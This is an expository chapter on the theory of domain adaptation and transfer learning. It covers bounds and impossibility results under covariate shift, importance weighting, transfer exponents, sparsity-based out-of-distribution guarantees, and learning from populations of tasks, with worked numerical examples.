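The numbers of source and target readings in any interval differ by at most one. The interval's probability therefore differs by at most 1/k between the two markets, so half the divergence is 1/k, or 0.001 for k = 1,000. Covariate shift also holds, because no reading occurs in both markets and one labelling rule can therefore cover both.

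Yet λ is close to 1. A cutoff that accepts i target readings must also accept at least i − 1 source readings. For any i from 1 to k, the two risks then add up to at least

(k − i)/k + (i − 1)/k = 1 − 1/k,

and if the cutoff accepts no target reading, the target risk alone is 1. The lowest sum is therefore λ = 1 − 1/k, which is 0.999 for k = 1,000. With enough source data, ERM returns a rule that rejects all the source fruit, and such a rule can accept at most one of the target readings.

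A richer class would not make the bound useful. If H contains the rules that accept up to j separate intervals, λ falls to 1 − j/k, but half the divergence rises to 2j/k, up to its maximum of 1. Their sum never falls below 1 because all of these classes contain the rule that rejects everything, which has a source risk of 0 and a target risk of 1.

To rule out that an algorithm could do better than ERM if it also used the unlabelled target fruit, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues compare two possible targets with the same inputs. The target fruit is all tasty in one, as above, and all bad in the other. Both targets satisfy covariate shift, and for each some rule in H is perfect. The learner's data are also identical for both, since the source labels are the same and the target sample has no labels.

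Any rule the learner returns is wrong about each target reading in exactly one of the two cases. The rule's target risks in the two cases therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Every possible pair of samples has the same probability in both cases, so in at least one case the learner has a target risk of 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2.

The no-free-lunch proof also pairs worlds that an algorithm cannot distinguish, but in that proof the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs. Here the learner may have unlimited data of both kinds and know both input distributions exactly, but it still has no evidence about the target labels. The theorem applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

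### Small joint error is not enough either

The other theorem concerns targets for which λ is small but the divergence is large. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues introduce it with two examples about reweighting, a method that gives more weight to the source examples that resemble target inputs and then runs ERM on the weighted sample.

Suppose source softness is uniform from 0 to 1, and source fruit is bad between 0.85 and 0.95 and tasty otherwise. The target market sells only fruit with softness between 0.95 and 1. H is again the set of cutoff rules. No cutoff fits the source perfectly. The best one, at 0.85, wrongly rejects only the tasty fruit above 0.95, so its source risk is 0.05.

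If the target fruit is tasty, this cutoff misclassifies all of it. Reweighting fixes this by giving nearly all the weight to source fruit above 0.95, which is tasty, so ERM moves the cutoff to the top of the range. If the target fruit is bad, the original cutoff classifies all of it correctly, and reweighting makes the learner misclassify all of it.

| Target fruit | Half the divergence | λ | Target risk of ERM | Target risk after reweighting |
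|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasty | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| All bad | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The table gives the risks that the learner approaches as its samples grow. The learner's data are the same in both rows, so nothing in them shows whether to reweight.

By itself, this pair is weak evidence against reweighting under covariate shift. In the second row, fruit between 0.95 and 1 is tasty in the source and bad in the target, so covariate shift does not hold. Reweighting relies on that assumption, so its failure there is expected.

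The theorem's construction fixes this by alternating source and target points between 0.95 and 1. In that range, source fruit has only odd-numbered readings and target fruit only even-numbered ones. The source readings are still tasty, while the target readings may be all tasty or all bad. Covariate shift now holds in both cases because no input occurs in both markets. The learner cannot tell the cases apart, and λ is small in both. The earlier argument shows that every learner, whether it reweights or not, has a target risk of at least 1/2 in one of the cases, with probability at least 1/2.

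Source and target share no inputs here, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the difficulty remains if the source gives the missing inputs a very small probability. This satisfies the assumption, made in many results on covariate shift, that every target input can also occur in the source. A learner with unlimited source data would eventually see the labels of these inputs, but for any particular sample size their probability can be so small that they almost never appear. With rich inputs such as emails or images, a target input rarely occurs in the training sample anyway.

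A more serious limitation is that these are worst cases. The hardest ones need labels that alternate between neighbouring readings, which does not happen with real fruit. The theorems therefore do not imply that adaptation usually fails, and the paper notes that it often works in practice. They do show that covariate shift, small divergence and small λ are not all interchangeable signs that two tasks are related. A learner without target labels needs both small divergence and small λ, or another assumption, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar labels.

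### The term that nobody can measure

In the alternating-points example, λ is 1 − 1/k if the target fruit is tasty and 0 if it is bad. The learner's data are identical in both cases, so no method can estimate λ from them. This is the main objection to using the 2010 bound as a guarantee for a particular system. The source risk and divergence that a user calculates can both be close to zero while the target risk is close to 1.

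Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires target labels, and that with enough of those there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. A user with target labels could skip the bound and test the finished rule directly. By the formula for held-out examples, 738 labelled target examples are enough to estimate one rule's target risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, without any assumption about the source.

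Most later theorems have the same problem. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates bounds that use many different distances between distributions, and marks at least 16 of the 24 entries as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

Zhao and colleagues try to replace λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. This term is zero under covariate shift, so they conclude that matching the inputs and achieving a low source error is enough for a low target error. The alternating points are a counterexample. The rule that rejects everything has no source error, the divergence is tiny and the labelling difference is zero, yet the target risk is 1. The bound holds if H contains the labelling rules of both distributions, a condition the theorem does not state. That condition fails here because no cutoff rule can produce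 alternating labels.

Judging that λ is small is therefore like judging that approximation error is small. It means believing that one rule in H works well on both the training and test distributions, and only knowledge of the task can support that belief.

### Features that look alike

The 2010 bound inspired methods that train a neural network to make the bound's two measurable terms small. The network maps each input x to features g(x), then predicts the label from those features. Training aims for a low source error and for features with the same distribution on source and target. In a domain-adversarial neural network, for example, a second network is trained to distinguish source features from target features, while the first is trained to produce features that the second cannot tell apart.

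The bound still holds for the features, but λ must now refer to rules that see only g(x). A transformation that removes differences between the distributions may also remove information a rule needs to predict well on both. In the extreme case, a constant g makes source and target features identical but leaves nothing to predict from. This failure would show up in training as high source error.

Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which a low source error does not imply a low target error. Source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2. The rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 classifies both domains perfectly, so λ = 0 for the class of intervals. If g adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are uniform on [0, 1], and no classifier can tell them apart.

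After this transformation, the source label is 1 for values above 1/2, and the target label is 1 for values below 1/2. Every prediction is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so any rule's source and target risks add up to 1. Reducing a rule's source error therefore raises its target error by the same amount, and a rule with no source error is wrong about every target example.

The transformation reduces half the divergence from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. The bound is as uninformative as before, and its large term is now λ, which the learner cannot measure, rather than the divergence, which it can. The transformation also raises the target risk. An interval that fits the original source perfectly has a target risk of at most 1/2, wherever its right-hand end lies, whereas a rule that fits the transformed source perfectly has a target risk of 1.

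A difference in label frequencies can force errors even without such a contrived transformation. If source and target features have the same distribution, any rule based on them predicts "tasty" equally often in both markets. Suppose 50% of the source fruit is tasty and 80% of the target fruit is. A rule with no source errors predicts "tasty" for 50% of the fruit in each market, so it must be wrong about at least 30% of the target fruit. More generally, the source and target risks add up to at least the difference between the label frequencies.

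Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers imperfectly matched features:

R_P + R_Q ≥ ½·(d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions do. The lower limit on the combined risk rises as the feature distributions become more alike. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from this result that methods which match features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. The bound is weak, though, because for perfectly matched features and label frequencies of 50% and 80%, it puts the combined risk at no less than about 0.04, while simple counting gives a lower limit of 0.30.

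The methods can fail even when the label frequencies are equal. In the example with the two intervals, half the labels are 1 in both distributions, so the theorem's lower bound is 0 although the combined risk is 1. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) proves a different lower bound, which correctly gives a target risk of 1 in this case. It also shows that the target error can be low or high even when the features match and the source error is low, and describes attacks that add misleading training data to steer these methods towards features with a high target error.

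Zhao and colleagues tested for the same effect on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose label frequencies differ. They trained domain-adversarial networks on four pairs of source and target. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source training accuracy kept improving. This pattern fits the theory and also appeared in further experiments with deliberately unbalanced data. But the digit collections differ in much more than label frequency, so the main experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from differences in label frequency.

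The decline would also be hard to detect. A user with no target labels would see source accuracy rising and the features becoming more alike, with no sign that it was time to stop. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the problem as an unobservable error that a method may introduce when it discards information that distinguishes source from target. It compares domain adaptation to causal inference, where conclusions also depend on assumptions about unobservable quantities.

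## Assumptions that make source data informative about the target

In the market with alternating softness readings, covariate shift held, but no learner could infer the target labels. Source labels are informative about the target only under a further assumption about the two distributions or about H. The oldest such assumption is that every kind of target input also occurs in the source.

### Overlap and importance weighting

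Source and target overlap if every region of inputs with positive target probability also has positive source probability. Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of source and target inputs, and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) for their ratio. Under covariate shift, the expected loss of a rule h at a given x is the same in both distributions. Call it L(x). Then

R_Q(h) = ∫ q(x)·L(x) dx = ∫ p(x)·w(x)·L(x) dx = E_P[w(x)·ℓ(h(x), y)].

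The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), so it needs p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is. A learner that knows w can therefore estimate target risk from n source examples alone, using the weighted training error

(1/n)·[w(x₁)·ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₙ)·ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)].

Minimising this quantity is called importance weighting. Shimodaira (2000) analysed it for maximum likelihood, and Gogolashvili and colleagues extend his analysis to kernel methods. With bounded weights and enough data, the learner approaches the best rule for the target instead of the source, so the mismatch error disappears.

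In the two markets where H contains single intervals of softness, the gap between the tasty bands holds 10% of the source fruit and 40% of the target fruit. Fruit in the gap therefore gets a weight of 4, and all other fruit gets a weight of 2/3. The expected weighted error is 0.42 for the interval from 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.26 for an interval that covers one band. These values equal the two rules' target risks, so the learner chooses the better rule for the target without seeing any target labels.

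Weighting increases the estimation error, because a few examples with large weights dominate the average. Suppose the target is uniform on a fraction ε of the source's uniform range. The weight is 1/ε inside that fraction and 0 outside it, so only about εn of the n source examples contribute. With ε = 0.001, that is about a thousand out of a million. More generally, the effective sample size is roughly n/E_P[w²], which is εn in this case and n/2 in the two markets.

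Whether weighting lowers the target error despite its higher variance depends on n. Suppose we again fit a straight line to y = x² + noise, with source inputs uniform on [0, 1], but the target inputs are now uniform on [0.9, 1]. On the target, an unweighted line has a mismatch error of 0.015 and a variance of about 3.4σ²/n. Weighting removes the mismatch error but fits the line to a tenth of the sample, which raises the variance to about 20σ²/n. With σ² = 1, the weighted line has a larger total error at 100 examples (0.20 against 0.05) but a much smaller one at 10,000 (0.002 against 0.015). The two errors are equal at about 1,100 examples.

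Weighting can't help when the target inputs lie outside the source's range. If the target is uniform on [1, 2] and no source inputs fall in that interval, every source example has weight zero. Even when the ranges overlap, some weights may be very large, and in practice the learner has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that capping the weights at a suitable threshold can speed up convergence, although it makes the weighted average a biased estimate of target risk.

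### When H contains the true relation

Weighting corrects for a difference between the best source rule and the best target rule. Under covariate shift, the two rules are the same if H contains the true relation between input and label. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that in that case ignoring the shift is close to the best strategy available.

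Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. With normally distributed noise, this is ordinary least squares. Ge and colleagues show that for large enough n, maximum likelihood on source data alone has an excess target risk of order

tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

up to a logarithmic factor. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse I_S⁻¹ describes how uncertain the parameters remain after training on the source, and I_T describes how much an error in each of them costs on the target. In linear regression, the trace is the quantity tr(Σ_Q Σ_P⁻¹) from the earlier variance formula.

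They also prove that for any algorithm, there are parameter values at which its average excess target risk is at least tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). This lower bound applies even to algorithms that know both input distributions, so it covers importance weighting. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a much smaller worst-case error. Shimodaira had shown only that it outperforms weighted versions of itself as n goes to infinity.

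Unnecessary weighting can increase the error, as the example with the target on [0.9, 1] shows. If H contains quadratics instead of lines, the mismatch error is zero with or without weights. The variance on the target is about 6.2σ²/n without weights and 30σ²/n with them, so weighting makes the error nearly five times larger.

With many features the difference can be far greater. Suppose the source has ten independent standard normal features, and the target has the same distribution with its mean shifted by a distance of 3. By the formula in Ge and colleagues, the trace is 3² + 10 = 19, compared with 10 without the shift, so the shift less than doubles the error of plain least squares. But the weights have a mean square of e⁹ ≈ 8,100, so a million weighted examples would be only about as informative as 120 unweighted examples from the target.

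The guarantee holds only above a certain sample size. For linear regression with d features, this threshold is of order d when the shift is small and d³ when it is large. The guarantee also fails if H does not contain the true relation. Ge and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong rule for the target, while the weighted version converges to the right one. They prove that weighting is minimax optimal in a specially constructed case of this kind, which is a much narrower result than their theorem for maximum likelihood.

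### Weighting in overparameterised models

Ge and colleagues, like Gogolashvili and colleagues, expect very large models to come close to containing the true relation. But Ge and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the Fisher information is invertible, so that the source data determine every parameter. A network with more parameters than examples can usually fit its sample in many ways. The theorem therefore applies to classes that are rich enough to contain the true relation and small enough for the source data to identify it, such as the quadratics in the x² problem.

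Weights also have less influence on a model that can fit every training example. If a rule has zero loss on every example, its weighted loss is zero for any positive weights, so the weights can't favour one such rule over another. For example, the minimum-norm linear rule that fits the data exactly is the same for any positive weights. Experiments with neural networks have given roughly similar results. Byrd and Lipton (2019), as described by Gogolashvili and colleagues, gave different classes different weights while training deep classifiers. The weights affected the classifiers early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. Xu and colleagues (2021) gave a theoretical account of this finding, but they also proved a generalisation bound for weighted training that suggests weighting can still be useful.

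Rich classes can be misspecified too. Kernel methods, for example, often search among smooth functions, which don't include the true relation if it has a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that under misspecification, weighting is needed to reach the function in the class that is best for the target. Weighting may be necessary even when a rich class contains the true relation. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Ma and colleagues (2023) that unweighted kernel ridge regression is minimax optimal with the right penalty if the density ratio is bounded. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite mean square, a version with capped weights is optimal, and plain empirical risk minimisation can be provably worse.

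Using a large model does not always make weighting unnecessary. Weighting is unnecessary if the model class contains the true relation and the source data determine it well. If the model fits every source example regardless of the weights, weighting may be ineffective, and performance on the target then depends on which of the functions that fit the data the training algorithm finds.

### A best rule in common

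Overlap and well-specification both work through covariate shift. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, instead make an assumption about risks. Let Δ_P(h) be the source risk of h minus the lowest source risk in H, and let Δ_Q(h) be the same difference on the target. The number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that

Δ_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C·Δ_P(h) for every h in H.

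A rule with no excess source risk then has no excess target risk either, so the mismatch error is zero. Label probabilities may differ between the distributions as long as a best rule for the source is also a best rule for the target. The exponent describes how quickly excess target risk falls as excess source risk falls.

Suppose that fruit is tasty below some true cutoff, and that ERM chooses among cutoffs. Distance from the true cutoff ranges from 0 to 1, and errors occur on one side only. Target fruit is spread evenly over this range, so a cutoff that is off by t mislabels a share t of the target fruit. Source fruit is scarce near the true cutoff, with a share t^ρ lying within distance t. If ρ = 2, a cutoff that is off by 0.1 has a target risk of 10% but a source risk of 1%.

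Among n source papayas, the closest to the true cutoff is typically at a distance t where t^ρ is about 1/n, so t ≈ n^(−1/ρ). We cannot locate the cutoff much more precisely than that from the source data. With m target papayas, the closest is at a distance of about 1/m, so n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. A million source examples are worth about 1,000 target examples if ρ = 2 and 100 if ρ = 3. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this rate holds when source and target labels are equally noisy. If the source labels are noisier, the source examples are worth even less.

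If ρ is below 1, source data are more informative than target data. With ρ = 1/2, source papayas concentrate near the true cutoff, and a thousand of them locate it about as well as a million target papayas would. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. A newcomer who samples mostly borderline fruit would benefit from it. It can also arise when source labels are cleaner, such as when the source data come from a controlled laboratory and the target data are noisy field data.

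Transfer exponents can show that a source is useful even when other measures make it look unhelpful. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.5, and softness is uniform from 0 to 2 in the source and from 0 to 1 in the target. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5, so the 2010 bound cannot guarantee a target risk below 50%. But every cutoff's target risk is at most twice its source risk, so the transfer exponent is 1 with C = 2, and the target risk falls to zero as source data accumulate.

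Overlap isn't necessary either. If H consists of linear rules through the origin, the label depends only on the input's direction. The learner can then find out everything about target inputs on a larger sphere from source inputs spread evenly over a smaller one, even though the two spheres share no points.

The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. In the example where source fruit is scarce near the cutoff, the exponent is 2 for transfer from source to target and 1 for the reverse. Symmetric measures such as the HΔH-divergence have the same value in both directions, so they cannot capture this difference.

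Without target labels, the main difficulty is that nobody can verify the assumption. In the example of the alternating softness readings, source and target share a best rule if the target fruit is bad but not if it is tasty, and the learner has the same data in both cases.

Target labels help, but simply pooling them with source data can be harmful. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) constructs a source and a target that share a best rule but have noisy labels. In the noisiest version, ERM on 100 target examples pooled with 80,000 source examples has an expected excess target risk of at least 1/4, while ERM on the target examples alone does much better. The source examples are so numerous that their noise determines which rule ERM returns. *On the Value of Target Data* describes a safer method, which minimises source error only among rules that the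 target sample has not shown to be worse than the alternatives. Without knowing ρ, this method does about as well as using the better of the two datasets alone.

The multitask paper proves that, even when the sources and target share a best rule, no algorithm can guarantee that adding sources will reduce target risk if labels are noisy and each source supplies few examples. A learner told which sources have the lowest exponents could reach any desired accuracy given enough of them. Without that information, it may be unable to tell informative sources from the uninformative ones that outnumber them. If labels have little noise, pooling all the data is nearly optimal.

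Later work also covers sources whose best rules do not all perform well on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, define the weak modulus δ(ε) as the largest excess target risk of any rule in H whose excess source risk is at most ε. If there is a transfer exponent ρ, δ(ε) is at most (Cε)^(1/ρ), which shrinks to zero with ε. For straight lines fitted to x² on [0, 1] and used on [1, 2], δ(ε) is always at least the mismatch error of 4/3.

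The modulus can also stay large because several rules are tied for best on the source. An image classifier might recognise an object by its shape or by the colour of the background, and both rules might be perfect on the source. If only shape works on the target, a few target labels can rule out the background rule, and plentiful source data can then refine the shape rule. Training on both datasets may therefore give a much lower risk than training on either alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that this kind of gain is impossible, beyond constant factors, when both the loss and the class are convex, as in linear regression.

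### Few relevant features

A learner with no target labels needs some other reason to choose shape over background. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) propose preferring rules that use few input features.

For example, a network might learn to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, then receive photographs whose top-left pixel is always yellow. One rule that fits the training data identifies the animal. Another, the XOR of animal and pixel colour, identifies the animal but reverses its answer if the pixel is yellow. Both rules classify every training photograph correctly, but the XOR rule is wrong about every new photograph.

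Nobody expects a real classifier to fail in this way, but none of the earlier assumptions explains why it wouldn't. Overlap fails because yellow pixels never occur in the source. H contains the true relation, but it can't be distinguished from other rules in H using source data. No finite transfer exponent exists, because the XOR rule has no excess source risk and a target risk of 1. Although λ is 0, half the HΔH-divergence is 1, its maximum.

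Aaronson and colleagues connect the example to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed so far supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally, but the two predictions differ from 2030 onwards. Suppose the features available for predicting a stone's colour are its type and the date. The green rule uses only the type, while the grue rule uses both, so a learner restricted to rules with one feature cannot choose grue.

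The theorem assumes that the true rule f uses at most k of n features (n is the number of features in this formula, not of examples), and that the learner considers only rules with at most k features. Let d be the VC dimension of the available rules once the k features are fixed. With a number of source examples of order

(d + k log n)/ε,

up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε and 1/δ, every rule h in the class that fits the sample perfectly has, with high probability, a target risk of at most ε. This holds on every target in which the features used by f or h have the same joint distribution as in the source. All other features may change arbitrarily.

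The proof uses the fact that whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features is the same on source and target, so is the probability of disagreement, and the ordinary bound for the source also applies to the target. The term k log n accounts for the search for the relevant features, since there are at most n^k ways to choose k of them. For k = 5, the term is about 46 with 10,000 features and 69 with a million.

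The features that h uses have to match because the sample may not rule out rules that depend on a feature that never varied. If k = 2 and f uses one feature, the XOR rule is still in the class and fits the sample perfectly, but its guarantee covers only targets in which the pixel stays red. The true rule for cats and dogs presumably uses many pixels, and nobody knows how many, so a limit high enough to admit it may well also admit rules that use an extra pixel.

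A preference for the fewest features would exclude this rule, but not every harmful one. Suppose that every cat in the source is photographed indoors and every dog outdoors. The rules "cat if the animal has a cat's face" and "cat if the photograph was taken indoors" each use one feature and fit the source equally well. In a target where half the animals of each kind are indoors, the second rule is right only half the time. A user who checked how often photographs were taken indoors might find no change. This does not contradict the theorem, because the joint distribution of face and location has changed. But a user would need to know which features the true rule uses to check for that change.

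The matching need not be exact. Suppose that every event that is defined by the relevant features and has target probability at least ε is at least r times as probable in the source as in the target. The required sample then grows by a factor of about 1/r. If 1% of the training photographs had a yellow pixel, unrelated to the animal, r would be 0.01 and the learner would need about 100 times as many examples. This is again an overlap assumption, but only on the relevant features.

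Aaronson and colleagues also prove an agnostic version, which allows for the possibility that no rule in the class is perfect. ERM then satisfies

R_Q(h_S) ≤ (R_P(h*_P) + λ)/r + ε,

with a sample of order (d + k log n + log(1/δ))/(r²ε²). The features that need to match are those used by h_S and by the rule that achieves the joint error λ. If they match exactly, r is 1. If the lowest source risk is 0.05 and λ is 0.15, the bound is 0.20 + ε for r = 1 and 0.40 + ε for r = 1/2. The divergence over all pairs of rules no longer appears, which is a real improvement when irrelevant features change. But λ remains, and it is as impossible to estimate without target labels as before.

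### Whether "few" depends on the description

Goodman anticipated the objection that grue is needlessly complicated. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green afterwards, people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", so green would seem the complicated concept to them. Which rule seems simpler can also depend on the choice of input features. If a dataset recorded the pixel's colour and the XOR of animal and pixel colour, the harmful rule would use one feature and the correct rule would need two.

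The choice of a code for structural risk minimisation raised a similar problem, but when source and target are the same, a badly chosen code weakens the guarantee but does not make it false. Under shift, the choice of description can determine whether the learner prefers the rule that is always right on the target or the one that is always wrong. Aaronson and colleagues accept that some such choice is unavoidable. They start by assuming that a learner receives information about the world through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound.

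A neural network's first layer usually mixes its inputs, so a rule that used three coordinates before the mixing may use all of them afterwards. The analysis therefore also covers rules of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the input x to k numbers and g labels the result. Such a rule depends on a k-dimensional subspace of the inputs, and rotating the coordinates does not change k. The guarantee still holds if source and target agree on the subspace spanned by the directions that the true and learned rules use.

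This reply requires much more data, because the VC dimension now grows in proportion to the number of features, n, instead of its logarithm. Aaronson and colleagues note that this growth is unavoidable, because linear rules through the origin need only a one-dimensional subspace and already have VC dimension n. With k = 5 and 10,000 features, the part of the VC dimension due to the search rises from about 46 to about 50,000, ignoring constants. The function g also needs restrictions, because even a single fixed square wave gives a class with infinite VC dimension.

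A more serious problem is that counting dimensions no longer excludes grue. If we code the animal and the pixel each as 0 or 1, their XOR is 1 exactly when their sum is 1. The harmful rule therefore depends only on the sum, so its subspace has one dimension, like the correct rule's. The same is true of the grue rule. If time runs from 0 to 1 with the change at 0.5, and we code sapphires as 0 and emeralds as 1, the rule predicts "green" exactly when time plus ten times the type lies between 0.5 and 10.5.

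To prefer the correct rule, the learner would have to prefer a g with one cutoff to a g with two. That preference also depends on how the data are described, because if grue were recorded instead of green, the correct rule would be the one with two cutoffs. The subspace version removes the dependence on a choice of axes, as Aaronson and colleagues claim, but solving Goodman's problem still requires assuming that some features are the right ones.

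### Predicting income in another state

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with 2024 United States census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 81,451 people in California and tested on 58,797 in Texas, all in the 30 occupations most common in the California data. After encoding, each person had 711 columns of data, 287 from features chosen for this task and the rest from features meant for other tasks.

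The model was logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Weakening the penalty lets the model use more columns. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, for five of the 17 penalty strengths.

| Columns used (average) | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
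| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changed between 102 and 702 columns, while accuracy in Texas fell by 9.5 percentage points. The fall began at about the point where the model started using columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. This fits the theory, but Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns their joint distribution, and nobody knows which features the true rule depends on.

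The number of columns probably explains only part of the loss in Texas. Between the last two rows, the model gained only 30 columns but lost 5.6 points there. The penalty was also 200 times weaker in the last row, so the weights could grow, and large weights on columns that behave differently in Texas would do more damage. The encoding may have added to the shift, because a column for a category found only in California is always zero in Texas. Ignoring sparsity made little practical difference in this case, because a user who chose the penalty by accuracy on held-out Californians would have picked the model with 449 columns, which is only 0.6 points below the best result in Texas.

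## Test tasks drawn at random from a population of tasks

A learner with census data from California alone can't tell how the relation between a person's records and income changes from state to state. But suppose it had data from 30 states picked at random, and the test state was also picked at random. The 30 states would then be a sample of states, much as papayas from a market are a sample of papayas, and parts of the theory for a single distribution would apply again, with each state treated as one example.

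### Two levels of sampling

A task here is a distribution of labelled examples, and we assume there is a population of tasks. N training tasks are drawn independently from the population, and m examples are drawn independently from each task. The test task is another independent draw from the same population, so training and test tasks have the same distribution even though their examples do not.

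The simplest case is predicting a number. Suppose that task means vary around a population mean θ with variance τ², and that examples vary around their own task's mean with variance σ². The learner estimates θ by averaging all Nm examples. The average contains N independent task deviations and Nm independent example deviations, so its error variance is

τ²/N + σ²/(Nm).

A new task's mean differs from θ by a deviation that the training data contain no information about. The expected squared error in predicting that mean is therefore τ² + τ²/N + σ²/(Nm). The table uses τ² = σ² = 1.

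| Tasks (N) | Examples per task (m) | Error in θ | Error in a new task's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10010 | 1.10010 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.10001 | 1.10001 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.01001 | 1.01001 |

Using ten times as many examples per task reduces the error in θ by about 0.1%, while using ten times as many tasks reduces it by 90%. Treating the 10,000 examples in the first row as independent draws would give an error variance of 0.0002, which is 500 times too small.

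The term τ² resembles a Bayes risk, because no amount of data from other tasks removes it. Labels from the new task do. If the learner knows θ and also has k labelled examples from the new task, the best linear combination of the two has an error of

σ²/(k + σ²/τ²),

compared with σ²/k for the k examples alone. Knowing the population mean is therefore worth σ²/τ² extra examples. That is one example in the table's setting, but it would be 100 if the tasks were more alike and τ² were 0.01.

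### Learning the hypothesis class from other tasks

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) uses two-level sampling to study a learner that chooses the hypothesis class H from data. Its example is recognising handwritten characters, where each task is to tell one character from all the others. A preprocessing step that removes small rotations and shifts helps with every character, including those the learner was not trained on.

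The learner starts with a family of hypothesis classes. For each class, it finds the lowest training error attainable on each training task and averages these errors over the tasks. It then picks the class Ĥ with the lowest average. Given a new task with some labelled examples, it runs ordinary ERM in Ĥ. Every class in the family has to be fairly small, because a class of all rules would fit every training task and be picked.

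Write r(H) for the lowest risk attainable in H on a task, averaged over the population of tasks, and H* for the class in the family with the smallest r. The learner's average risk R̄ on new tasks then splits into four parts:

R̄ = B̄ + [r(H*) − B̄] + [r(Ĥ) − r(H*)] + [R̄ − r(Ĥ)],

where B̄ is the average Bayes risk. The first bracket is the approximation error of the family. The second is an estimation error one level up, which arises because the learner saw only N tasks. The third is the ordinary estimation error on the new task. A richer family can lower the approximation error, but it also makes it more likely that some class suits the N training tasks by chance.

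For neural networks that share one set of features across tasks, Baxter proves that on the order of b tasks are enough for the learned features to work on new tasks, where b measures the complexity of the available feature sets. When N tasks are learned together, each needs on the order of a + b/N examples, where a is the number needed by a learner that already knows the right features. If a = 100 and b = 10,000, then, ignoring constants, a single task learned alone needs 10,100 examples, while 100 tasks learned together need about 200 each. The total is Na + b, so the b examples needed to find the features are spread across the N tasks.

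The guarantee for *new* tasks is more demanding. In this example it requires about 10,000 training tasks, and extra examples per task do not replace them. This number is an upper bound, so fewer tasks may be enough in practice. Baxter cites a 1998 experiment by himself and Bartlett, in which a learner trained on 400 Japanese characters to acquire a measure of distance between images, then used it successfully to learn 2,600 other characters.

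### New tasks without labels

Often the new task comes with inputs but no labels. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) study this case in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, using flow cytometry as their example. A flow cytometer records several properties of each cell in a patient's blood sample. Before a pathologist can diagnose leukaemia, someone has to mark which cells are lymphocytes. The measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons, so a boundary that separates lymphocytes from other cells in one patient may be wrong for the next. However, experts can draw the boundary for a new patient by looking at a plot of all the patient's cells, which shows roughly where it lies.

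A learner can do something similar by using a rule f(P_X, x) that depends on both the input x and the task's input distribution P_X. If we treat the pair (P_X, x) as a single input, the average risk of f over the population of tasks is an ordinary risk, with its own Bayes risk, approximation error and estimation error. But the training pairs are not independent, because all the cells from one patient share the same P_X. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the average risk of their method, a regularised form of ERM, still approaches the lowest possible value as the number of tasks and the sample size per task grow.

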